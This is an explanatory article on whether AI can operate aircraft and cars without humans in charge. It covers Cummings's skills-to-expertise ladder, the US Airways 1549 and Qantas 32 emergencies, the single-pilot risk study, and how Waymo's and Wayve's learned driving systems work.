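# What current AI lacks for operating aircraft and other safety-critical vehicles without humans: common sense, continual learning, causal reasoning and ethics

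## What a vehicle must do when no human is in charge

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck, aircraft or other craft controlled by its own software. Many such vehicles are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill people aboard or nearby. The US Army Air Corps landed a Fokker C-14B automatically as early as 1937, using a guidance signal from the ground, as the journalist Jon Kelvey recounts in *Aerospace America*. People still disagree about whether software can do the whole job with no human in charge, and whether it needs mental capacities that people have and present AI may lack. Writers on the subject usually name four: common sense, causal reasoning, continual learning and ethical judgement.

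Driving and flying are mostly routine control, which means keeping the vehicle on its intended path by holding a lane, speed or altitude. When the plan itself is no longer a good one, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out why, choose a new plan and answer for the result. A car driver does both jobs and rarely notices the difference. US flight rules make the supervisory role explicit by giving the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and permission to depart from the rules as far as an emergency requires.

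Haitham Baomar, who develops AI autopilots, told Kelvey that the difficulty is building a system that can tell something is wrong while the relevant sensors still give normal readings.

### The four capacities

The definitions below concern what a system does. They leave open whether anything inside it resembles human understanding.

Common sense is everyday knowledge of objects, people and conventions, applied to situations nobody prepared for. Testing it requires a scene found in neither the training data nor the rule book that an ordinary competent adult would handle easily. A driver who sees a farmer waving both arms beside a bend slows down because there may well be cattle round the corner, even though no traffic code defines that gesture. Similarly, a good pilot queries a clearance that makes no sense for the flight, such as a descent towards an airport on the wrong side of the country,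 which the controller plainly meant for another aircraft with a similar call sign.

Causal reasoning is working out what produced an event and what an action would change, rather than knowing what usually occurs together. Suppose an airliner's indicated airspeed drops suddenly in cloud. Lowering the nose helps if the aircraft is really slowing, but sends a healthy aircraft into a dive if ice has blocked the probe that measures airspeed. The instrument shows the same number in both cases. Similarly, a car may drift left because of a crosswind or a soft tyre, and only the crosswind stops when trees shelter the road. To test for causal reasoning, an examiner changes one thing at a time. The system's response should change when the examiner removes the true cause, but not when they remove something that merely accompanied it.

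Continual learning is learning from new experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. A neural network trained on new data tends to lose what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so testing for continual learning requires measuring performance on the new task and repeating the old tests. Pilots who use an airfield every week learn that a new hangar causes turbulence across the runway in a north wind, and they allow for it. Drivers in a city where small delivery robots have begun to cross the streets learn within days how the robots behave at a kerb.

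Ethical judgement means weighing the interests of the people an action affects, including deciding when to break a rule. A driver at a red light with an ambulance behind may edge over the stop line to let it through. A pilot whose only engine has failed over a town may have to choose between a busy road that is certainly within reach and an empty field that may not be. An examiner has no answer key for this kind of judgement. The closest substitute is agreement with decisions and reasons that informed people would accept, and those people will disagree on some cases.

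### How the software is built

The traditional design is a chain of programs. Perception software turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction software estimates where they will be over the next few seconds. Planning software generates possible paths, scores them for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress, and selects one. A control loop then adjusts the steering and brakes, or an aircraft's control surfaces, many times a second.

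Engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next, so after a near miss they can find out whether the software failed to detect the cyclist or detected the cyclist but mispredicted their path. The drawback is that a stage can discard information that later stages need. If perception reduces a pedestrian to a moving box, the planning stage doesn't receive the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

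An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one neural network that turns sensor data into a path or control commands. Developers train it on recordings of human driving or by trial and error in simulation. Such a network doesn't have to discard the phone, but it also gives engineers no list of objects to check. Designs that mix the two approaches are common.

The learned parts acquire their behaviour in much the same way in either design. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway SNCF and others, describe the standard form, supervised learning. The developer collects n examples, each pairing an input x (a camera image, say) with the correct answer u. The model is a function h whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. Training looks for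 the values of θ that minimise the average error over the examples:

(1/n) Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ)

where L, the loss, measures how far the model's answer lies from the correct one.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three ways the result can go wrong. The chosen family of functions may contain no good match for the real task. The search may settle on mediocre values of θ. And the examples are only a sample of the inputs the system will meet, which leads to generalisation error. This third problem is the most relevant to operation without a human, because traffic and weather have a long tail of situations that are each rare but together occur often. If ten thousand kinds of odd event each turn up once in ten million miles, a vehicle will meet one every thousand miles on average, and its training data may contain no examples of most of these kinds.

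The developer fixes the model's parameters, θ, before release, and they do not change while the vehicle is in service. This frozen model still responds to what the sensors picked up a few seconds ago, but it does not learn from its trips. The company can collect recordings from the fleet, retrain the model and issue a new version, so learning continues outside the vehicle. Online learning, in which a system learns from data it gathers in operation, is possible, but Delseny and colleagues restricted their analysis to systems that finish learning before they enter service, which they considered a reasonable first step towards certification.

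### Operating limits, fallbacks and levels

Developers define an operational design domain, the limited set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which they intend the vehicle to operate. A robotaxi's domain might cover the mapped streets of one city and exclude heavy snow. Narrowing the domain reduces the number of surprises, but some, such as a farmer waving, can still happen inside it. It also means the vehicle has to detect when it is about to leave the domain, for example because there is fog ahead.

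A vehicle that cannot continue needs to reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can get to by itself. For a car this usually means stopping at the roadside, which takes seconds, though stopping on a railway crossing or across the doors of a fire station would not be safe. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway or another surface where it can land, which can take hours over an ocean. A road vehicle can often stop and leave the supervisor's work for somebody else to do later, but in the air a person or an automated system has to do that work immediately, while the aircraft is still flying.

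SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects errors |
| 3 | Drives within its domain and requests a takeover when it cannot continue | May look away, but must take over on request |
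| 4 | Drives within its domain and reaches a minimal risk condition alone | Nothing, while the system drives |
| 5 | Drives wherever a competent human could | Nothing |

Operation with no human in charge starts at Level 4. Robotaxis without a driver are Level 4 vehicles, and Level 5 does not exist.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) numbers its levels differently from SAE. Its lower levels cover AI that assists people or works jointly with them. The agency added Level 3, "advanced automation", to its concept paper in June 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, quotes the agency as explaining that the human user may then be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". EASA's Level 3 is therefore closer to SAE's Level 4 than to SAE's Level 3.

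### How far an airliner's automation goes

A modern airliner flies itself for long stretches. Once the crew have entered a route, the autopilot holds the heading, altitude and speed required for it, and on a suitably equipped runway, a function called autoland can land the aircraft.

Conventional autoland depends on the Instrument Landing System, or ILS. An antenna at the far end of the runway transmits a signal that marks the centreline, and another near the touchdown end marks the correct slope of descent. The aircraft's receiver uses the two signals to calculate how many degrees the aircraft is off course, left or right and high or low, and the autopilot steers to bring that error to zero. The system needs working transmitters on the ground and a crew to tune the receiver, select the approach, lower the flaps and wheels, watch the instruments and break off the landing if something looks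 wrong. Within those limits it works very well. Mike Stengel, an aerospace consultant, told Kelvey that pilots must use autoland when visibility falls below a set threshold and the cloud base is under 200 feet, conditions in which they can see little for themselves.

The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in July 2013 illustrates the limits of automation. The Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather, and the crew had to judge the descent by eye because the runway's instrument landing system was out of service. By Kelvey's account, the aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to bring it down. But the autopilot was already set to an altitude above the aircraft, so it began a climb. The pilot switched it off and pulled the throttles to idle, probably expecting the autothrottle, a separate function, to hold the speed, which it was no longer doing.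 The aircraft slowed until it stalled, and its tail struck the seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died.

The automation had followed its settings throughout, but it did not detect that the pilots had asked for a climb when they wanted to land. The pilots missed the falling airspeed too, and the acting head of the US accident investigators said that they had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand". Clint Balog, a pilot and psychologist who studies cockpits, told Kelvey that the more the automation does, the less transparent it becomes, and the harder it is to keep a pilot ready for the moment it fails. Software should be compared with the human actually in charge, whose manual skills have faded with disuse.

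No airliner in service can go from gate to gate without a human, because it cannot taxi itself and somebody has to talk to the controllers. Some light aircraft have a system that lands them if the pilot collapses, but it is only for emergencies. Automating the physical work of a flight looks achievable. In late 2019 and the first half of 2020, Airbus had a modified A350-1000 taxi, take off and land automatically in France, with a safety crew aboard. It used cameras and image recognition to find the runway in place of ILS signals. Airbus had gathered the images over two years and hundreds of piloted flights. Baomar and the computer scientist Peter Bentley trained a neural network on professional pilots' handling of a simulated Boeing 787, and reported that it held the approach path in crosswinds of 50 to 70 knots, in which the standard autopilot kept disengaging. The result is striking, but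 it covers only routine control in a simulator and leaves most of the supervisor's work still to be automated.

Certification is a further obstacle. Flight software in the United States has to satisfy DO-178C, a standard under which developers trace each piece of code to a written requirement. Delseny and colleagues stress that learned components differ from conventional software because data, not instructions, determine what they do. There may therefore be no line of code to trace to a requirement such as "avoid the tower". Sanjiv Singh, who runs the autonomous-flight company Near Earth Autonomy, told Kelvey that neural networks do not fit the standard because they are nondeterministic, so an aircraft flown at the same water tower 100 times might pass it on the left 40 times and on the right 60. That problem seems less fundamental, since it affects only some systems. A frozen network normally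 gives the same output when given exactly the same input.

Regulators have started writing rules for such components. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. The proposal covers only AI that assists people or works alongside them. According to Ryan, the agency had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

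### What was operating in December 2026

Robotaxis are by far the largest case of vehicles carrying the public with no human aboard in charge. In February 2026 Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless-car company, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, after 15 million rides in 2025. By October it was running about 4,000 cars in 15 cities and giving over half a million paid rides a week, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Tesla's service was much smaller. Waymo's total can be partly checked against data from California's regulator, which recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). People elsewhere still assist the cars remotely, responding to a car's request for help or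 suggesting a path without driving it directly.

In China, the search company Baidu runs a comparable service, Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports from the company's results that the service had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. The distance is for autonomous driving in general, not just driverless taxi rides, and the cities include London, where the cars are still being tested. Apollo Go offers fully driverless rides in Shenzhen, Dubai and other cities.

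Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Aurora Innovation, an American developer, had ten in operation in December 2025, then cut the number early in 2026 while it prepared new hardware, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). One of its routes, between Fort Worth and Phoenix, is over 1,000 miles long, farther than one driver can legally go without a long rest. These trucks carried an observer in the cab because a partner had asked for one. The second generation, which followed in July, was to run without the observer, according to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts the company's total at 440,000 autonomous miles by June, roughly what Baidu's cars cover in two days. Aurora aimed to have more than 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026.

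In the air, small parcel drones have made deliveries for years under remote supervision, and larger cargo aircraft are now being tested. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) describes a US government programme that lets manufacturers fly real missions before their aircraft are certified. The programme's first uncrewed flights were in Louisiana in late August, when the helicopter operator Bristow flew Elroy Air's Chaparral, a hybrid-electric freighter. Two other companies flew automated versions of the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility aeroplane, with a safety pilot aboard. Joby flew its Caravan from coast to coast while an operator monitored it from the ground, and said the safety pilot made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing. Reliable Robotics flew its Caravan in Albuquerque with a remote pilot in California.

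Electric air taxis that take off vertically carried no paying passengers in the United States in 2026, and the Federal Aviation Administration had certified none by 1 December, AIN reports. Most of the American designs will have a pilot. In 2023, China's regulator certified EHang's EH216-S, a pilotless two-seater, for short flights on preset routes, supervised from the ground.

Large passenger jets still fly with two pilots. EASA considered allowing one pilot at the controls during cruise from 2025, and only one aboard sometime in the 2030s, but it has dropped both dates.

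## The case that the gaps rule out operation without a human

Some engineers, cognitive scientists and pilots hold that software should not have sole charge of a vehicle whose failure can kill until it can do a human supervisor's work. Most of them accept that computers are better than people at routine control. But they argue that a vehicle in service will eventually meet a situation its developers did not prepare it for, and that whoever or whatever is in charge must then understand what is happening. They think current AI cannot do this reliably, and that a human must therefore stay in charge however well the vehicle performs on ordinary days.

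### Cummings's ladder

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, has developed this argument in the most detail. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) added expertise as a fourth level to the engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of human work into skills, rules and knowledge.

| Rung | What it takes | On the road | In the air |
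|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Practised control that corrects small errors | Staying in lane | Holding heading, altitude and speed |
| Rules | Recognising a situation and applying a stored procedure | Stopping at a stop sign | Finding and following the checklist for an engine warning |
| Knowledge | Using a mental model to form a plan | Recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves | Choosing between a river and an airport after losing both engines |
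| Expertise | Judgement, built on varied experience, when much is unknown | Making sense of several signs that contradict one another | Dealing with failures in conditions unlike any met before |

Uncertainty increases from one rung to the next. Computers excel at skills as long as their sensors are reliable, which is why airliners can land themselves more precisely and smoothly than pilots do. Rules also suit computers, because a procedure is a list of if-then steps, but a computer can pick the right procedure only if it has perceived the situation correctly. Cummings left knowledge and expertise mainly to people. She also thought that expertise depends on the kind of experience a person has, so a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a failure is less of an expert than one who has handled many failures in the same number of hours.

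Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, placed machine learning low on this ladder because she thought it did only the bottom-up half of the reasoning that driving requires, which builds a picture of the world from sensory data. Driving also requires top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in what the senses miss. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver infers where the rest must be from the visible pieces. By her account, a vision network matches those pieces against patterns from tens of thousands of training images, and fails if the snow has changed the pattern too much. She called this brittleness, and wrote that such networks "lack any sense of causality", which people rely on when they decide what to do in a new situation.

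One of Cummings's examples is a crash between a driverless shuttle and a tractor-trailer. The truck driver was backing up very slowly to get more room and expected the shuttle behind to back up too, as most drivers would. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not drive in reverse. A reverse gear and one more rule might have prevented this crash. But Cummings argues that drivers negotiate like this all the time, and that engineers who add a rule or a batch of training images after each failure will never cover every case.

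The ladder is still useful for sorting tasks, but her explanation of why machine learning sits low on it is dated. She was describing networks that label objects in images. A network trained to predict how a whole scene will continue has to infer what is hidden from its sensors, such as the rest of a lane under snow, and that is at least a rudimentary kind of top-down reasoning. How well this works on a road has to be tested, because it can't be determined from the architecture alone.

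Cummings has kept to her conclusion as the technology has changed. In *AI Deployment Lessons Learned* (2024), she wrote that "probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty." In an interview with the journalist Ian Krietzberg, when Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week, she gave the example of a man juggling in the middle of a San Francisco junction. She said developers could probably teach a car to recognise him, given perhaps a million images of jugglers in different poses, clothes and light. She was more worried about the rotating lights on police cars and fire engines, which confuse vision systems in ways that nobody knows how to fix. She suggested that a car could recognise an emergency vehicle by other means and pull over until the lights have gone. This would make the car safer without improving its understanding of what it sees, so on this point she is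 close to the engineers who think safety does not require understanding.

Cummings has a broader objection to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argued that it is "inherently unreliable" and unfit for settings where people could die, at least until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, the false outputs it presents as fact. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research, cites her and makes the same point about any system whose acceptable failure rate is close to zero, where "plausibility does not substitute for assurance". This matters for vehicles because some developers now build driving systems on related models. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (September 2026), she said that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", since a chatbot gives different answers to the same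 question. This part of her case is weaker, because developers can switch off the random choice among likely answers that causes most of the variation. The harder problem is that, even with the randomness switched off, nobody can list in advance the inputs that will produce a wrong answer.

She told Krietzberg that slow city streets were the right place for driverless cars, and that she wished Waymo ran from every airport to the city centre. She does not count these cars as counterexamples, because she thinks none of them operates without a human. All of today's "self-driving" cars, she told Physics Today, have remote operators "babysitting them".

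### Patterns without a model of the world

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader version of the argument in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. They argued that deep learning finds statistical regularities linking inputs to outputs but does not build a model of how objects, people and events affect one another. Such a system does well on cases that resemble its training examples but can fail absurdly on a case that differs slightly.

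On this view, more data does not solve the problem because no collection of recordings can cover every rare situation. People need far fewer examples because their general knowledge applies to cases that nobody has recorded. Someone who knows that objects fall, that fallen objects can roll and that children chase balls can anticipate the danger when a melon drops off a lorry outside a school, even without having seen it happen before. Marcus and Davis therefore wanted developers to build in basic knowledge of time, space, causality, physical objects and people, and to combine it with learning.

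Other researchers have applied the idea to vehicles. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) proposes a hybrid system in which deep learning identifies what is in the camera images, and a separate program of logical rules checks whether the result makes sense, corrects it if necessary and explains the decision. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues more generally that an agent in an open environment has to represent what it knows, detect when two of its beliefs conflict, and infer new facts from old ones. According to the paper, machine-learning systems "do not, by themselves" provide these functions, and combining these functions with learning from data remains a major challenge.

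The claim that common sense must be explicit is the weak step in this argument. Written-out facts and rules make a system easier to inspect, which is an advantage when lives depend on it. But people use common sense without being able to write most of it out, and a network might hold equivalent knowledge in a form that nobody can read. The argument from the long tail is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the knowledge is stored. It requires only that the system handle situations unlike its examples, and any design can be tested for that.

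### Two emergencies

Defenders of human pilots often cite two flights in which the crew saved everyone aboard. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger had about three and a half minutes before the aircraft came down. Almost at once, he started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, which kept the flight computers fully powered. The checklist put that step much later. The controller offered him runways at LaGuardia and at Teterboro in New Jersey, but he judged that he could reach neither and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived.

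Cummings put the captain's choice of the river on the knowledge rung because he ran a quick mental simulation of each option. She also credited the automation, writing in 2014 that after a complete engine failure the A320's computers trim the aircraft, calculate the ideal glide speed and adjust the pitch for landing, a pitch that pilots find difficult to maintain by hand. She mentioned a switch that seals the hull for a water landing, but the crew ran out of time before they reached it on the checklist. A computer would have reached it in time, though the switch would have made little difference because the rear fuselage was damaged.

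The famous decision is less clearly beyond a machine than it looks. Software can calculate whether a glider with a given height, speed and wind can reach a given runway. US investigators later had pilots fly the emergency in a simulator. Some who turned back immediately reached a runway, but a run in which the turn was delayed by 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, ended in a crash. Software might have turned within a second or two, but to be right, it would also have had to conclude in that time that neither engine would recover, and to weigh the danger to people in a dense city if the aircraft fell short.

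On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 flying from Singapore to Sydney with 469 people aboard. *Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) reports that debris damaged hydraulic, electrical and structural systems in the left wing, and that the aircraft's fault display listed 53 failures. A training exercise that good crews find hard may have two or three. The sensors were sending the automation bad data. According to *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* in Communications of the ACM, some of the automation's messages were dangerous, including a prompt to move fuel from intact tanks into damaged ones.

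The crew ignored that prompt and flew a holding pattern near Singapore to gain time. They spent about 50 minutes working through the messages. Mohrmann thinks the decisive step was to stop counting what had failed and establish what still worked, building a new picture of the aircraft from scratch. The crew then tried the controls gently, first at holding speed and again with the flaps out, to see how the aircraft would behave on the approach. They were using causal reasoning, because they changed one thing and watched what followed. The aircraft landed and nobody was hurt.

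The table below sorts the main steps on the two flights by the capacity they called for.

| Step | Capacity | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| **US Airways 1549:** trimming the aircraft and calculating the glide speed | None beyond routine control | Flight computers |
| Starting the generator ahead of its place in the checklist | Causal reasoning | Captain |
| Rejecting both airports and choosing the river | Causal reasoning, ethical judgement | Captain |
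| **Qantas 32:** holding height and heading after the burst | None beyond routine control | Autopilot |
| Listing the faults and the procedure for each | Rule-following | Fault display |
| Refusing to pump fuel into damaged tanks | Common sense, causal reasoning | Crew |
| Working out what still functioned | Causal reasoning | Crew |
| Testing the controls before the approach | Causal reasoning | Crew |

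Of the four abilities, the crews used causal reasoning most often. Neither crew had to learn a lasting new skill in the air, so continual learning played no part, although both drew on decades of experience. The captain's legal power to depart from the rules also mattered, because following every prompt could have led to the loss of the A380.

Both flights are good evidence that a supervisor sometimes needs these capacities, but poor evidence about what AI can do, because the automation on both aircraft was conventional software that followed hand-written rules. Nobody has shown that a modern learned system would have pumped the fuel into the damaged tanks. Mohrmann does cite 2023 research on AI's limits in building causal mental models, but AI has changed a great deal since then. Qantas 32 also happened to have three extra experienced pilots aboard to help, making five in all.

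Another difficulty is that people remember these flights because the crews succeeded. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots stalled a flyable aircraft without recognising the stall, and everyone aboard died. Cummings herself cites the crash as a case of pilots who lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope with the uncertainty. Mohrmann adds West Air Sweden Flight 294, a cargo jet whose left-hand display falsely showed the nose rising steeply. The captain pushed the nose down, and the aircraft hit the ground less than two minutes later. The other pilot's display disagreed, but the warning about the disagreement had vanished because the display was designed to remove clutter at extreme angles.

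Mohrmann argues that many pilots have lost the ability to improvise because airlines have trained them to follow procedures so faithfully, on such reliable aircraft. He wants training to restore that ability. If he is right, having a human in charge does not guarantee judgement at the top of Cummings's ladder, and an argument for keeping pilots has to count the emergencies they mishandle as well as those they survive.

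### Counting what pilots prevent

That count is difficult because investigators study crashes closely but hardly look at uneventful flights. In a NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) compared this to a Second World War problem. Officers wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places without holes, since aircraft hit there had not come back. A regulator who sees only accidents will likewise see human error, which analysts find in up to 80% of them, and may conclude that removing the human would remove the danger. Holbrook and colleagues call any safety forecast for autonomous aircraft "incomplete and inherently suspect" if it leaves out what people do to keep flights safe.

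They gave examples of such work. In one set of flight records, a crew reset the selected speed early enough to avoid exceeding a limit at 1,000 feet, an action no accident database would contain. In an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports, only 12.4% of flights fully kept to the published route and heights. Crews and controllers evidently adapt the plan most of the time, though the analysis could not show why, or whether the changes made the flights safer.

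The best-known figure from Holbrook and colleagues is that 20% of flights have a malfunction that requires the crew to act. They took it from a working group of US regulators and industry on cockpit automation, and NASA did not measure it. A NASA team later used it to estimate that pilots had intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. The estimate appeared in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main North American pilots' union.

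The article does not show the whole calculation, but it can be rebuilt. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. If 20% of them had a malfunction, crews dealt with about 125,800 malfunctions per accident. If human error played a part in 80% of accidents, the number of malfunctions for each accident of that kind is higher:

629,000 × 0.20 / 0.80 ≈ 157,000

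The arithmetic is sound, but "intervened" can include minor actions as well as those that prevented a crash. A malfunction may be a failed pump with a working spare, where the crew read a checklist and turn a switch. Software could do that, and in modern aircraft it often does. Nobody knows how many of the 157,000 flights would have crashed if the crew had done nothing, or how many a computer could have handled.

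It is more useful as a measure of what an automated replacement would have to achieve. Suppose that removing pilots would prevent every accident involving human error. This is a generous assumption, because many such accidents have other causes too and software makes errors of its own. It would prevent one accident in about 786,000 flights, but the same number of flights has 157,000 malfunctions. If the software turned even two of those into accidents that a crew would have prevented, flying would become more dangerous. The software would have to handle more than 99.999% of them without an accident just to keep flying as safe as it is now, and it would also have to deal with storms, traffic conflicts and mistaken clearances, which the 20% does not cover. The supporters of human pilots have shown that this standard is demanding, but not that software would fail to meet it.

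### The pilots' associations and the single-pilot study

The pilots' unions want at least two pilots in the cockpit of every airliner. In August 2025, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) made this case to the UN's aviation agency with the federations of transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA). Their paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, argues that flights constantly depart from the plan because of weather, equipment faults, diversions and unruly passengers, and that two pilots who share an understanding of the situation can adapt and catch each other's mistakes. The federations add that more automation would bring new errors in design and programming. Tanja Harter, president of the European Cockpit Association, a union body, also told Communications of the ACM that things often go wrong on flights.

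The unions have jobs to protect, and they accuse manufacturers and airlines of pursuing lower labour costs, but neither motive is evidence of who is right. The federations overreach when they write that the development of AI in aviation is "uncertain for even the most elementary of applications", because Airbus had shown automatic taxiing, take-off and landing with image recognition five years earlier. Their argument about human adaptability is stronger.

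They rely heavily on a study that EASA commissioned on flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews with industry, a large survey, earlier research and two experiments in airliner simulators. They asked whether this arrangement could be as safe as today's, and concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it is. They named these problems:

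- **Incapacitation.** A second pilot notices sweating, closing eyes or an illogical input, and can ask a question. Sensors are slower and less accurate, and software that looks for strange inputs has little to go on during hours of cruise in which the pilot need not touch anything.
- **Fatigue and drowsiness.** Cabin crew can look in on the lone pilot, but may notice too late.
- **Sleep inertia.** A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, and in an emergency will probably not wait that long before joining in.
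- **Cross-checks.** A lone pilot has to check their own work. An aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but not all the relevant ones.
- **Physiological needs.** Healthy pilots go to the toilet on average a little over every two hours, and the experiments assumed a solo stretch of 150 minutes.

Most of this list concerns the weaknesses of a person left alone, such as drowsiness, confusion on waking and needing the toilet, which would not arise in an aircraft with no pilot. Some arguments from the wider debate also concern such weaknesses. For example, a researcher argued at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference that pilots calm each other down and relieve each other's boredom. The study did not test AI for common sense or causal reasoning, so it does not show that AI lacks either.

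Parts of it do bear on flight without a human. If the lone pilot collapses, the aircraft has to fly safely on its own at least until the other pilot is awake and fit to take over. Rutten and colleagues list the systems needed for this among the costly developments still to be made. They also found that automation did not adequately replace the second pilot when one person had to carry out the procedures for a system failure. An uncrewed airliner would have to fly safely and handle system failures with no pilot on board to take over.

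The result is also weaker than the unions claim. Rutten and colleagues could not assess several of the proposed systems because manufacturers had not supplied the details, and EASA notes that the study used the current cockpit design as its reference. The finding of "not demonstrated" does not settle whether a redesigned cockpit would be safe enough, but IFALPA treats it as agreement that the risks are "beyond tolerable levels". EASA responded by putting new technology into cockpits that still have two pilots, including systems that monitor the crew's alertness and reduce their workload. It will consider smaller crews only if experience with two-pilot cockpits proves that the technology makes flights safer.

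## The case that AI is learning these capacities from data

Companies that train neural networks to drive generally argue that a large network picks up common sense and causal reasoning by learning to drive, so these capacities don't have to be built in as separate parts. Their reasoning is that a network cannot predict well what a cyclist or a lorry will do next without capturing something of why they move as they do. On this view, developers need to supply varied driving data, a model that has already learned from far more than driving, and a simulator for practising situations missing from the data.

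Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, starts from the same problem as the critics, the long tail of rare situations. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview from November 2025, he said that every drive brings something new, so a car has to reason about things it has never seen. That day the car had come across a road worker rolling out some kind of carpet at a pedestrian crossing, and had to work out whether it could pass without giving way. Kendall does not think more data is enough. He said that a network with unlimited data would amount to a lookup table, but nobody can afford to collect that much, so the network has to learn more from each example.

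Kendall's answer is a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. Wayve's first, in 2018, had 100,000 parameters and simulated a view of the road only 30 pixels by 3. Its successor, GAIA, simulates several cameras and other sensors at once. Kendall credits this training with behaviour such as creeping forward at a blind turn until the view round the corner is clear, and slowing down in fog. A human driver creeps forward by causal reasoning, knowing that moving the car will change what the driver can see. But human drivers do this in the training data, so a network could have copied the habit without learning the reason for it.

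Tesla extends the argument to ethical judgement. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote in October 2025 that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", small versions of the philosophical puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that a network trained on human driving will learn human values. In one of his examples, a car can either drive through a large puddle or go round it in the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but Elluswamy wrote that there was "enough visibility" to rule out an oncoming car, according to the post reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*.

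Writing a rule for how much risk a puddle of a given size justifies would be hard, so learning the trade-off from examples makes sense. But a network that copies drivers also copies the values they show when they speed. There are also hardly any recordings of someone choosing whom to endanger in an emergency, whereas thousands of drivers meet puddles every day.

### How Waymo's driver works

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a driving system that learns from data and carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. The system is built around a foundation model, a large network that developers train broadly and then adapt to several tasks.

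The first is a sensor fusion encoder, which combines several moments of camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry further information about the scene. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI for *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list all the variables that good driving needs. Training therefore determines what the embeddings contain. Understanding AI infers from an earlier Waymo paper that a pedestrian's embedding may include the position of the head, arms and legs.

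The second part is a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, then fine-tuned it on driving. It is meant to interpret unusual scenes. Suppose a vehicle is on fire ahead but the next lane is clear. The sensor fusion encoder finds enough room to pass, but the vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

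Both parts feed a world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible trajectories, each giving the car's position over time. During training, the error in the decoder's output passes back through the network and adjusts all three parts. If information about where a pedestrian is looking improves the predictions, the encoder learns to keep it.

Waymo uses two encoders because the vision-language model is too slow and too imprecise to control a car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the vision-language model supplies "hints", while the faster part handles immediate control. So the component with the broadest knowledge has the least influence when something appears from behind a parked car and the vehicle has a fraction of a second to respond. People also react to such events before they think, but this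 limits what knowledge from the web can contribute, and it will help most with problems that unfold over several seconds.

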